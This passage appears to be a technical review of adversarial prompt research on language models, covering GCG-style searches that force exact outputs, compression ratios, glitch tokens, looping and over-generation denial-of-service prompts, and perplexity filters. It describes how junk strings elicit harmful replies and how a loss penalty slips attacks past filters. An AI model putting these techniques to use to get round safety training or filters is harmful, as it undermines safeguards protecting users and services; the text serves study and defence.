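Harmful statements had the highest loss of the four groups with the readable request but the lowest with junk prompts. Length and style can't easily explain this reversal, because both rows for each model cover the same texts. The most likely explanation is that safety training made Llama 2 less prone to repeat harmful text on request but had much less effect on its response to junk.

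Without safety training, the harmful statements might have been even easier to force. Running the same search on the version of Llama 2 from before safety training would test this.

The junk prompts had a lower loss than the readable request for all four groups, even though only the readable request always contained the target. This is understandable because the search adjusted the junk prompts to minimise this loss, while a chat model may answer the readable request with something like "Sure!" before repeating the sentence, which raises the loss even if the model complies. On Vicuna, though, the readable request had the lower loss for all three groups of harmless text.

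### The shortest prompt that works

Instead of fixing the prompt's length, one can ask how short it can be. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, defined the adversarial compression ratio of a target $y$ as

$$\text{ACR}(y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the target and $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly $y$ under greedy decoding. In one of their examples, a 4-token prompt produces the 12-token sentence "To be or not to be, that is the question." The ratio is $12/4 = 3$.

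They proposed the ratio as a test of whether a model has memorised a text from its training data, and they count the text as memorised if the ratio is above 1. To estimate the ratio, their program starts with five random tokens and runs GCG. If that succeeds, the program tries again with one token fewer. If it fails, the program adds five tokens and allows 20 per cent more steps, because longer prompts usually take longer to optimise. The program may miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio can be higher than the estimate.

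A text that occurs many times in the training data is easier to force than a similar text that doesn't. On Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, 100 famous quotations had an average ratio of 1.17, and 47 per cent of them had a ratio above 1. After ChatGPT paraphrased the quotations, the average fell to 0.68 and the share above 1 fell to 11 per cent. The paraphrases kept the meaning, so the exact wording must have mattered.

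Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens and never found a prompt shorter than its target. This result was almost certain in advance, though they present it as a check on the method. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so by the counting argument at most about one string in 50,000 can have a shorter prompt. Even a perfect search had at most a 0.2 per cent chance of finding a shorter prompt for any of the 100 strings.

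They also tested sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training, and again found no shorter prompts. This result is more informative than the other check because the counting argument doesn't rule out shorter prompts for these sentences.

More recently, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) got a different result on a larger model, Llama 2 13B, in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They ran the procedure on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. They found a 22-token prompt for the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05. A famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky took a 14-token prompt, a ratio of 1.21, so the ratio for the unseen text was nearly as high as for the familiar one.

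Cooper and colleagues' result doesn't quite meet the original definition, because they counted a prompt as successful if the geometric mean of the target tokens' probabilities was at least 0.9. A 23-token target could therefore have an overall probability as low as $0.9^{23}$, or 9 per cent, and one of its tokens could be improbable enough for greedy decoding to choose another. The successful prompt also reuses several words from the remark, which the definition of the ratio allows but the junking problem would not if those words carry meaning.

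Cooper and colleagues relaxed the criterion because the original program can mark a prompt as successful when it doesn't produce the target. The program checks all the target tokens in a single pass and stops as soon as each one is the most probable at its position. In exact arithmetic, greedy decoding would then produce the target. But generating one token at a time gives slightly different rounding errors, which can change which token is most probable when the margin is tiny. In 16 runs on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, they found 11 prompts that were wrongly marked as successful. They do not claim that this affected the published ratios, but it is a reason to generate the reply before counting any search as a success.

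A readable instruction not to produce a text seems to make little difference to the ratio. Schwarzschild and colleagues told Llama 2 7B Chat in the system prompt not to give famous quotations, then searched for a few tokens to add after a request for one. For five quotations, they report average ratios of 6.54 with the instruction and 4.74 without it. They also write that the instruction made compression slightly harder, so the two figures are probably swapped. Either way, a few added tokens were enough to make the model give the quotations. These ratios count only the added tokens, not the readable request, so they aren't comparable with ratios for complete junk prompts.

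Larger models may need shorter prompts for familiar text. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the share of famous quotations with a ratio above 1 grew with model size across four Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that a "compression ratio" falls with size in most model families, up to 7 billion parameters. The paper treats this fall as a sign of stronger memorisation, so its ratio is probably prompt length divided by target length, which would make the two findings agree. *Obliviate* (2025) applies the ratio to Llama and Qwen models, but mainly to test a method for removing memorised Harry Potter sentences. These results don't show whether unfamiliar text also becomes easier to force as models grow.

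### Output tokens per prompt token

With random targets, there is no familiar text to help the search. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how many random tokens an attacker can force for each input token under their control. For a given number of controlled tokens $a$, he found the target length $t_{\max}$ at which half the attempts succeed. The control ratio, which he calls the attack multiplier, is

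$$\kappa = \frac{t_{\max}}{a}$$

In the first experiments, the attacker could change the input vectors freely, and one vector controlled about 24 output tokens on Pythia-70M and about 128 on Pythia-1.4B. (A smaller set of runs on Pythia-1.4B gave 119.) This number didn't always rise with model size, since it was only 105 on Pythia-2.8B.

Meyer and colleagues, who note that their task is similar to Fort's, found the same roughly linear growth on newer models. They got about 138 tokens per vector for Llama-3.2-1B, close to Fort's figure for Pythia-1.4B, which has vectors of the same size. Fort saw no big difference between random and natural targets in his initial tests, but Kuratov and colleagues later found a large one.

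Token prompts control far less. Fort tested them only on Pythia-70M, by replacing the first tokens of a random 40-token input. To force a target half the time, he had to replace 11.7 tokens for a one-token target, 16.7 for two tokens and 33.4 for four. The control ratio for the four-token target is $4/33.4 = 0.12$, or about eight prompt tokens for each target token.

Fort also gives 0.12 as the average over the three lengths, but this depends on an unusual weighting, which seems to give the least precise estimate the most weight. The ratios are 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120, and the first is the most precise. The standard method, which gives more weight to precise estimates, yields 0.093 with his error margins, or about 11 prompt tokens per target token.

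Both figures probably overstate how many prompt tokens are necessary. Fort's search tried every vocabulary token at each position in turn and kept the best, but it never revised earlier choices, as GCG and greedy random search can. Bhargava and colleagues sometimes forced very improbable single tokens with four prompt tokens or fewer, though on larger models.

The gap between vectors and tokens mostly reflects how much information each can carry. A vector on Pythia-70M has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while one token from the vocabulary carries 15.6 bits. The 24 target tokens that one vector controls amount to about 378 bits, so controlling one bit of output takes about 22 bits of vector input. For token prompts, Fort's figure is about eight bits. Tokens are therefore more effective per bit, which Fort attributes to the model having learned from tokens rather than arbitrary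 vectors.

The distance between the attack and the target text seems to matter little, at least for vector attacks. On Pythia-70M, Fort could put up to 100 random tokens between the vector and the target with no visible loss of control. With 2,000 tokens between them, one vector still controlled about eight output tokens. If token prompts behave similarly, the few template tokens between a user's message and the reply should not make junking the model much harder.

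### Forcing an exact nonsense string

For any model with a vocabulary of 32,000, strings of 20 random tokens have an average loss of at least $\ln 32{,}000$, or 10.4, per token, which is at least 207 in total. A readable 20-token sentence with a loss of 3.2 per token, which appears to be the average for the Harry Potter sentences, has a total loss of 64. On average, a prompt therefore has to remove more than three times as much loss to force a random string as to force that sentence.

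By the counting argument, a 20-token prompt is barely long enough in principle. At Fort's rate of eight prompt tokens per target token, a 20-token target would need a 160-token prompt. The true minimum for a typical random string probably lies between these two lengths, but the 160-token figure is an extrapolation, since Fort's token experiment used a very small model and stopped at four target tokens.

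Schwarzschild and colleagues write that GCG can elicit any output if the prompt doesn't have to be short. On chat models, however, Cherepanova and Zou's success rate for random strings stayed below 3 per cent with 20-token prompts. In the 2026 chat-model tests described in *Claudini*, GCG was usually far from forcing even ten random tokens with a 15-token input. But both searches used short prompts and limited computation. Nobody seems to have repeated Cherepanova and Zou's full comparison on a chat model released in 2025 or 2026.

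The junking problem rules out asking the model to copy the string, which would be much easier but not completely reliable. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a newer and larger model, to repeat 50-token Wikipedia passages exactly. It did so about 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the passage was in its training data.

Nonsense with a regular pattern may be much easier to force than random tokens. Loops are very predictable, so a string that repeats "the" 20 times could have a total loss far below 207. A prompt would mainly have to start the loop and, if the target includes the end of the reply, stop it after the twentieth word.

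## Inputs that turn the reply itself into junk

A search for junk output with no fixed target needs a score other than the loss $F(x)$. Researchers have tried spelling, repetition, length and ratings from other language models, but these measures often give conflicting results.

### Measuring junk

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores replies to disturbed inputs. The spelling score is the share of a reply's words that are among the 10,000 most common in English. The grammar score is one minus the number of mistakes per word that an automatic checker finds. Another language model also compares each reply with the tested model's reply to the undisturbed input, taking relevance into account. A win rate of 50 per cent means that the disturbance did no harm.

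Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, looked mainly at length. If a reply has $L$ tokens and the model's context window (the length of text it can nominally handle) is $C$ tokens, its over-generation factor is

$$\text{OGF} = \frac{L}{C}$$

A reply "stalls" if it reaches the length limit without an end-of-reply token. The test for loops counts the tokens after the last run of eight tokens that had not occurred earlier in the reply. A high count means that the reply ended in repetition.

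Each measure misses some junk. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) includes a reply that loops through the same few sentences about American industrialisation. It would score well on spelling and grammar because its words are common and its sentences grammatical. Word salad passes the loop test because it rarely repeats eight tokens in a row. A correct answer full of rare names, though, would score poorly on spelling.

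Length is a particularly poor sign of junk. In one example from Manu and colleagues, a meaningless string follows a request for a poem comparing open-source software with communism. The reply is long and rambling, but it stays on the subject and attempts the poem, so a grader checking for coherence might well pass it. Conversely, a reply of twenty garbage tokens followed by a normal ending would look harmless by any measure of length.

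The over-generation factor is also hard to compare between models. A reply of 4,096 tokens has a factor of 1 on Llama 2 and 2 on Pythia-6.9B, but only 0.03 on a model with a 128,000-token context window.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* proposes measuring how much next-token probabilities shift when the input changes slightly. This measures stability rather than whether the reply is junk, since switching from one sensible answer to another also shifts the probabilities.

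### Why nonsense in rarely means nonsense out

Zheng and colleagues changed how an input was split into tokens without changing its text. A tokeniser normally splits a given text in one fixed way. The word "cat" may be a single token, but the vocabulary also contains "c" and "at", so the same letters could reach the model as two tokens. Ordinary training data never contains such splits. Typing can't produce them either, so an experimenter has to feed the tokens in directly.

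They tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks, using random finer splits and splits into single characters. The table shows the average share of normal performance that each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages somewhat overstate performance, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions. When given single characters, OLMo 2 fell from 85.4 to 36.4 per cent on easy science questions, most of which have four options. That is 43 per cent of its normal score, but guessing alone would have earned about 29 per cent of that score.

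The unusual splits helped on some tasks. Llama 3.1 normally receives a long number in groups of three digits counted from the left. Grouping the digits from the right, as people do with commas, raised its accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent.

Models without chat training did much worse. With single-character input, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 scored at most 0.317 on spelling and 0.260 on grammar. One answered a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear" and soon began repeating itself. Most of the improvement from base to chat models came from the first stage of chat training, which uses instructions paired with good responses.

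To find out which part of this training mattered, Zheng and colleagues repeated it on a small Llama model, changing one thing at a time. With normal training, the spelling score was 0.786. It fell to 0.07 when they removed the template separating the instruction from the response, and to 0.181 when they kept the template but filled both parts with pieces of one continuous text. A plain template with the words "Question" and "Answer" worked about as well as the usual one. The model apparently has to learn that the reply is a separate turn that doesn't have to continue the style of the message.

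Two further tests support this explanation. The base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B both repeated an oddly split word correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. But when given a misspelt word and a correctly spelt word that was oddly split, both did little better than chance at picking out the misspelt one. So both could recover the oddly split word but treated it as misspelt. The base model then continued the apparent misspellings, while the chat model answered in ordinary English.

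A chatbot user can't remove the chat template, so a junk message still reaches the model as a user's turn. This is consistent with the chat model's reply to one of Cherepanova and Zou's failed strings, which it described as cryptic. In *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, Neyroud and Corley (2026) often got repetitive, unrelated or meaningless replies when their searches failed, but their model had no chat training and refines all parts of a reply in parallel.

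There is little evidence on complete gibberish. Zheng and colleagues' inputs still had a meaning that the model could recover, and the "cryptic" reply is one example, so it doesn't show how often such replies occur. Sending a few thousand random strings to a chat model and counting the incoherent replies would take little compute, since it requires no search.

### Tokens with unformed embeddings

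A single token can sometimes turn a reply into junk when a long random string does not. In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins drew attention to these "glitch tokens" with the example "SolidGoldMagikarp", a vocabulary entry that caused erratic replies. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that such tokens can cause repetitive, nonsensical or completely unrelated output.

The usual explanation is a lack of training. A model learns what a token means from the texts that contain it. If a token almost never occurs, its embedding may stay close to its random starting values. When the token appears in a prompt, the network receives a vector it has not learned to interpret.

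Vocabularies contain such tokens because of how developers build them. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and the intermediate tokens stay in the vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rastructure", a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B formed on the way to "Infrastructure". When the longer word occurs in a text, the tokeniser completes the merge, so the fragment doesn't reach the model. A token can also be rare because developers built the vocabulary from different text than they used to train the model.

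The basic test for a glitch token is to ask the model to repeat it. To avoid testing the whole vocabulary, detectors first rank the tokens by how suspicious they look. Land and Bartolo's 2024 method looks for unusual embeddings, such as very short vectors, and then runs the repetition test on the candidates. Another detector, GlitchHunter, looks for clusters of glitch tokens in the embedding space.

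GlitchMiner uses the model's uncertainty instead. It asks the model to repeat token $t$ and computes the entropy of its prediction:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid t) \log p(v \mid t)$$

The entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. An ordinary token should give an entropy near zero, because the right answer is in the prompt.

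Computing the entropy of every token would require running the model once per token, so GlitchMiner estimates it from gradients, much as GCG estimates the effect of replacing a token. To keep these estimates reliable, it considers only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token. It then computes the true entropy of the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the token with the highest true entropy.

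Wu and colleagues counted a token as a glitch token only if the model failed to repeat it under three different wordings of the request. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens GlitchMiner selected were glitch tokens, as were 980 of the first 2,000. This is about 10 per cent more than earlier detectors found. The search became less productive as it went on, with only 368 glitch tokens in the second 1,000.

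It may be possible to find some glitch tokens without running the model. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analysed the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into token scores in GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. The analysis recovered a Chinese glitch token that users had already reported. This shows that a glitch token can leave a visible trace in the weights, but a single known token doesn't show how many others the method would find or miss.

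### How common glitch tokens are and what they cost to find

Tang and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, several released in 2026. They called a token a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it out or count its characters. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Vocabulary | Glitch tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 6,240 | 19.5% |
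| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 22,026 | 17.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 36,045 | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 15,878 | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 29,451 | 11.9% |

The average over all ten models was 14.9 per cent. But miscounting letters is a common weakness of language models and doesn't mean that an embedding is unformed. Tokens that failed only the counting test made up 15 to 29 per cent of the glitch tokens, depending on the model. Without them, the average would be between 10 and 13 per cent. The two Llama models share a vocabulary, yet the larger one had 6,148 fewer glitch tokens, so the count partly reflects a model's general ability.

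A model can fail one of these tests without producing junk. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model received "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token, and described a game about building forts. When the string contained a space, the model correctly described a library of icons. The first answer was wrong but coherent. Their tests also cut off every reply at 64 tokens, so they could not have revealed a very long loop. Nobody seems to have measured what share of glitch tokens makes current models produce nonsense. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of the problem in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, including one of an endless loop, but such reports give little indication of how often it happens.

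It is practical to test every single-token input for a given prompt. A vocabulary has roughly $10^5$ entries, and testing each one three times takes between 96,000 runs for Mistral and 786,000 for Gemma 4. The lower figure is close to the number of evaluations Rando and Vaiter allowed for a single target, though each of their evaluations took one pass through the network, while a glitch test also generates a short reply. Testing every pair of tokens is impractical, since Llama 3.1 has about $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ possible pairs.

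Finding just one glitch token is much easier. At the rates in the table, a searcher drawing tokens at random would need five to eight attempts on average.

Tang and colleagues also developed a repair that leaves the model unchanged. Their program replaces each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, which it chooses in advance by comparing how the model handles different splits. This fixed 85 per cent of glitch tokens on average and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.9 to 2.3 per cent. Because the text stays the same, the repair is good evidence that the fault in these cases lies in how the model handles the token, rather than in the string of letters. It also fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that chat models cope well with unusual splits.

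Tang and colleagues tried a cruder repair, deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens. This fixed 37 per cent of the glitch tokens on Llama 3.1 8B and 41 per cent on Qwen3.8-27B. But the tokeniser could no longer build many ordinary tokens, including "Infrastructure", and the total number of glitch tokens rose on both models.

Glitch tokens can make a harmful reply more likely, as well as a garbled one. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and 23.4 per cent of the replies were unsafe. Replacing the tokens reduced the rate to 6.1 per cent for the same text.

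### How loops sustain themselves

Once a model has started to repeat itself, each repetition makes the next one more predictable, as in a chorus or a list. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance of leaving a loop is 10 per cent after each repetition and never changes. The chance that the loop lasts for 50 repetitions is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 per cent. Now suppose that the chance of leaving starts at 10 per cent but halves each time. The chance that the loop never ends is then

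$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{0.1}{2^k}\right) \approx 0.81$$

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a loop can be almost permanent even if the model could easily have avoided entering it. Greedy decoding makes a loop even harder to escape because it never selects a less probable continuation.

Some models asked to repeat a word do so for a while and then drift into unrelated text. Yona and colleagues traced this fault to a feature called the attention sink. In many transformers, later positions direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. This seems to help the model write fluently, because attention that isn't useful elsewhere does little harm there.

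In Llama 2, the sink forms in two steps. At each position, heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to other tokens, but the first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, which distinguishes it from later tokens. A few units in an early perceptron then detect this difference and add very large values to the first token's vector, which causes later layers to attend to it.

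A long run of one word confuses the first step. Suppose $k$ other tokens come before $n$ copies of the word, and every attention score lies between $-c$ and $c$. With softmax attention, the share that goes to the other tokens is at most

$$\frac{k e^{c}}{k e^{c} + n e^{-c}} = \frac{k}{k + n e^{-2c}}$$

This share shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the last copy receives almost the same information as if it were the only token in the sequence. Yona and colleagues prove that its vector also approaches that of a lone token. The network marks the copies as first tokens, and they become attention sinks too.

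Producing these false sinks took about 450 copies on the first Llama model, 1,000 on Llama 2, 1,200 on Mistral 7B and 4,000 on Llama 3 8B. Some words never produced them on Llama 2, however often they were repeated. Different tokens from the same group could also produce false sinks without any repetition, so a filter that looks only for repeated words would miss some cases.

When Yona and colleagues switched off the units they had identified, the abnormally large vectors shrank, which is good evidence that these units create the false sinks. They then wrote a patch that holds one unit at its normal value for every token after the first. The patch stopped the fault in their examples and changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points. However, they did not measure how often repetition leads to junk replies. Their two-step account is most complete for Llama 2,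 because the first attention layer works differently in the other models.

The two effects may sometimes follow one another. A looping reply fills the input with copies of the same words, so it could eventually produce false sinks and break out of the loop. In Yona and colleagues' example about American industrialisation, the first Llama model stopped repeating the word "poem", wrote a few fluent sentences on the new subject and then began repeating those.

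### Replies that do not stop

*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), by Geiping and colleagues, is an early broad account of attacks with goals other than getting forbidden replies. According to Manu and colleagues, the paper used GCG and repeated strings to suppress the token that ends a reply, which made replies drastically longer. Companies care about long replies because they occupy expensive hardware and slow the service for other users.

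Manu and colleagues tested how easily a searcher who sees only the reply can find such inputs. Their first program imitates evolution, starting with 20 prompts of three to seven word-like tokens. In each round, it keeps the ten prompts that produce the longest replies, then mixes and randomly alters them to create new ones. A run of 500 rounds makes about 10,000 queries. For DeepSeek-Coder, they stopped after 387 rounds to save computation.

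They tested the resulting prompts on three models, using random sampling and limiting each reply to four times the model's context window (16,384 tokens for Llama 2 and Phi-3). The table shows the share of replies that were at least as long as the context window.

| Input | Phi-3 Mini | Llama 2 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the search | 52.1% | 17.4% | 13.3% |
| Three to seven random words | 13.9% | 14.0% | 16.3% |
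| Request never to stop | 33.3% | 12.2% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary instructions | 4.0% | 4.7% | 5.4% |

The search clearly worked on Phi-3, but it did only slightly better than random words on Llama 2 and slightly worse on DeepSeek-Coder. Manu and colleagues' figures therefore don't support their claim that it beat every alternative on all three models. The share of replies that reached the limit was similar for both kinds of prompt, at 0.7 per cent for each on Llama 2 and 1.6 against 1.8 per cent on DeepSeek-Coder.

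The high rates for random words may be due to the choice of models and the input format. Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder were base models here, and base models learn to continue documents, some of which are very long. Phi-3 is a chat model, but the search used each prompt as the entire input, without a chat template. Over-long replies may therefore be much rarer when someone types the same words into a chatbot.

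The second program is a small neural network that learns to write prefixes of up to 64 tokens. Manu and colleagues trained it on Llama 2 7B by rewarding it for prefixes that led to long replies. They then ran 1,000 tests per model, and for Llama 2 7B they also tried random prefixes.

| Prefix | At least one window | At least two | Four (the limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
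| Random tokens | 64.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Trained network | 88.2% | 36.0% | 28.7% |

Random tokens made moderately long replies five times as common but had almost no effect on the longest ones. Those required training a network, which, on the published schedule, worked with the full reply length only after 35,000 queries.

The prefixes also worked on Phi-3, where 46 per cent of replies reached the limit, compared with 2.3 per cent without a prefix. On the chat version of Llama 2 13B, the share of replies longer than one window rose from 0.5 to 35.2 per cent, but none reached the limit. Chat training may have protected this model, though it is also larger than the others. All the models are small and old by 2026 standards. A commercial service can also set a lower limit on reply length.

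It is also unclear how much of this text was junk. Manu and colleagues defined a measure of repetition, but their main results cover only length. Models often get worse when text runs longer than what they were trained on, so replies two or more windows long may well have ended in nonsense. Researchers could check this by scoring coherence separately before and after the end of the window.

### Is any junk easier to get than a chosen reply?

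Getting a model to produce junk of any kind is no harder than forcing the easiest specific piece of nonsense. A searcher could choose the opening of a repetitive loop as the target and minimise $F(x)$, as in the junking problem. The model might recover after the forced opening, just as it may refuse after beginning a harmful reply. But repetition reinforces itself, so a long enough opening would probably keep the loop going for a while.

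The results for random inputs also suggest that it is easier to make a model produce junk of any kind than a particular harmful reply. If 14 per cent of random prompts produce a reply longer than the context window, finding one takes about seven attempts on average. A random string would hardly ever produce a particular harmful opening of ten or twenty tokens.

But those seven attempts produce only a long reply, from a model running without its chat template. Similarly, trying five to eight random tokens turns up a glitch token, but it may only make the model miscount letters. Chat training works directly against junk by teaching the model to answer messy messages with fluent text. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that this training generalizes to inputs unlike any in the training data, whereas safety training seems to generalize less well to the strings that Cherepanova and Zou found.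 A chat model might therefore be easier to push into a fluent forbidden reply than into nonsense.

The published budgets aren't directly comparable, because a query and a function evaluation take very different amounts of work. Rando and Vaiter's limit of 100,000 evaluations, at about 135 tokens each, comes to roughly 14 million tokens. Manu and colleagues' evolutionary search made a tenth as many queries, but each one generated a whole reply. If replies during the search on Phi-3 averaged about 5,700 tokens, as they did in the later test, the search generated about 57 million tokens. It also produced hundreds of prompts instead of one.

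A fair comparison would run two searches on the same chat model, one for inputs that make the reply begin with chosen text and one for inputs that produce any reply a coherence judge marks as junk. Both searches would use the model's normal template, the same number of free tokens and the same total computation. No published experiment seems to have done this.

The comparison would also need a sample of random strings, because their success rate determines how much a search has to do. If one random string in 100 produced junk, 300 tries would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a search program would hardly be worth building. If the rate were one in a billion, the searcher would need a score that improves gradually as the strings get closer to producing junk, such as a falling probability of the token that ends the reply.

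## What the discovered strings look like and how well they survive change

The strings that greedy random search finds are easy to tell from ordinary messages. The examples that Rando and Vaiter published mix scraps of words from many languages with bits of program code, punctuation and stray symbols. Some still contain exclamation marks from the starting string. Three of the strings for Mistral 7B contain reserved control tokens, which the program could pick because it drew from the whole vocabulary.

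Rando and Vaiter compared the perplexity of their strings with that of 3,000 conversations with GPT-4. On all four models, the junk strings had much higher perplexity than ordinary text of similar length, and the two distributions were clearly separate. Strings that led to the most harmful and coherent replies were about as improbable as those that reproduced the target opening most closely.

Cherepanova and Zou give figures for their 20-token junk prompts on Llama 2 7B, and for random and readable prompts. As with their Harry Potter figures, the values labelled as perplexity appear to be natural logarithms.

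| Prompt | Reported value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Junk, found by search | 11.73 | about 124,000 |
| Random tokens | 11.56 | about 105,000 |
| Readable | 4.10 | about 60 |

According to Rando and Vaiter, the gap between junk strings and ordinary text is larger than the gap Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas found for suffix attacks in 2023. They see this as a sign that meaningful text makes an attack harder to detect. Averaging may explain part of the difference. If a message has 20 readable tokens and a 20-token suffix with the values in the table, its average log-perplexity is about 7.9, which gives a perplexity of about 2,700. The message would look far less extreme than a junk string even if its suffix were just as improbable.

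### Filtering by perplexity

A perplexity filter blocks any message whose perplexity is above a threshold. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any readable harmful request in AdvBench, so none of those requests triggered the filter. It blocked every prompt from the search program. A second version of the filter computed perplexity over windows of ten tokens and used the highest value, so that a long readable passage could not hide a short stretch of gibberish.

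Choosing a threshold is hard because some ordinary messages also have high perplexity. Suppose a service blocks messages with a perplexity above 2,000. It allows a plain English question that scores 60 and blocks a junk string that scores 124,000, but it also blocks a programmer's harmless message containing code with unusual variable names, which scores 5,000. If one ordinary message in 1,000 is like this, a service that handles a million messages a day raises 1,000 false alarms in that time. A threshold of 10,000 would let the code through and still block the junk string.

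*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which evaluates defences for Google's Gemini models, also warns that one threshold may not suit every topic, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens, but poorly against one that produces readable text. Rando and Vaiter's 3,000 conversations don't show how many false alarms a real service would have, because they include GPT-4's fluent answers as well as people's questions.

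A searcher who knows about the filter can add a term to the loss that penalizes high perplexity. In the 2023 tests, a small penalty almost always got attacks past the plain filter, though less reliably past the windowed one. For junking, the penalty would push the search towards readable text, and at some point the result would no longer be junk. Nobody seems to have measured how much harder the search becomes when a junk string also has to pass a filter.

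Rando and Vaiter would rather train models to resist junk strings than rely on filters, partly because filters need extra computation. The extra computation may be a minor concern, since a model already computes token probabilities as it processes a message. The Gemini paper suggests that a well-designed filter might therefore add none.

### Did training create the strings?

Rando and Vaiter use the perplexity results to support their claim that the strings are natural backdoors. An ordinary backdoor is a hidden trigger that somebody plants, for example by adding examples of it to the training data. Their argument for natural ones runs as follows:

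1. The strings work: they make safety-trained models begin harmful replies.
2. Nobody planted them.
3. The models assign them extremely low probability, so they were probably rare or absent in training.
4. Therefore, the strings' effect emerged by itself during training.

The success rates support the claim that the strings work. Rando and Vaiter assume, without testing it, that nobody planted them. This is reasonable because the search found strings for dozens of unrelated targets on models from four companies, whereas someone who plants a backdoor normally chooses a particular trigger.

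The strings' low probability is much weaker evidence. In Cherepanova and Zou's figures, random strings are almost exactly as improbable as the strings that work. Greedy random search also chooses tokens only for their effect on the loss, whether or not they fit the tokens around them, so its results would have high perplexity even if training had created no triggers.

The conclusion can also mean two things. One is true of everything a trained model does, because training set all the weights. The more interesting one is that the model learned to connect a particular string, or something like it, with a harmful reply. High perplexity counts slightly against this claim. If a string never occurred in training, the model could not have learned a response to that exact string, so the string's effect must come from a combination of things the model learned separately.

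A better test would use two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Researchers would search for strings on the first model, then try them on the second along with random strings of equal perplexity. If the discovered strings worked on both models far more often than the random ones, their effect would probably come from the training data. If they worked only on the first model, their effect would be an accident of its particular weights.

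Cherepanova and Zou's tests with different targets come closest to such a control. Their search made chat models produce many readable sentences but hardly any strings of random tokens. What a model has learned therefore strongly affects which replies a search can force, but this doesn't show that the model learned the prompts that force them.

### Traces of meaning

The strings have more structure than random tokens. On average, about two of the 20 tokens in Cherepanova and Zou's prompts also occurred in the target. Sharing more tokens did not clearly help, since the correlation with success was only 0.06 and not statistically significant.

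Other tokens relate to where the target text came from. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although these words never appeared in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The models were probably trained on many Wikipedia articles and news pages, so these words may make that kind of text more likely.

Similar clues appear in Rando and Vaiter's longer strings. One string for a target about a fraudulent email contains "emails" and "login", and one for a target about share prices contains "sales" and "Street". The search started from exclamation marks, so these words were not in the starting string. Some could be there by chance, since a 100-token string has room for many words. But if they contribute to the effect, the search works partly by finding keywords related to the target, and the strings are not entirely meaningless.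 One could test this by removing all words related to the target from the vocabulary before the search and measuring how much the success rate falls.

Rando and Vaiter suggest that some tokens also function like a handwritten attack template. Some of the harmful replies included a disclaimer, such as saying the content was for educational purposes only. They take these disclaimers as a sign that the string steered the model away from a refusal by suggesting an acceptable context, which they offer as a plausible explanation but did not test.

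Cherepanova and Zou also joined the prompts into one long text and measured its entropy, which is lower when the text has more regular patterns. Entropy was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for junk prompts and 12.06 for readable prompts, so junk prompts were about a fifth of the way from random to readable. The paper defines this entropy as the uncertainty about a token given the one before it, but the values are too high for that. An uncertainty of 13 bits would require a typical token to be followed by thousands of different tokens, but the joined text had at most 16,000 tokens in total. The values may instead be the entropy of pairs of neighbouring tokens.

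If so, the lower entropy means that the junk prompts reuse more pairs than random strings do. This could reflect something the model learned, or it could come from the search. Exclamation marks left over from the starting string would lower the entropy. It would also be lower if the gradients tended to favor the same tokens for many targets.

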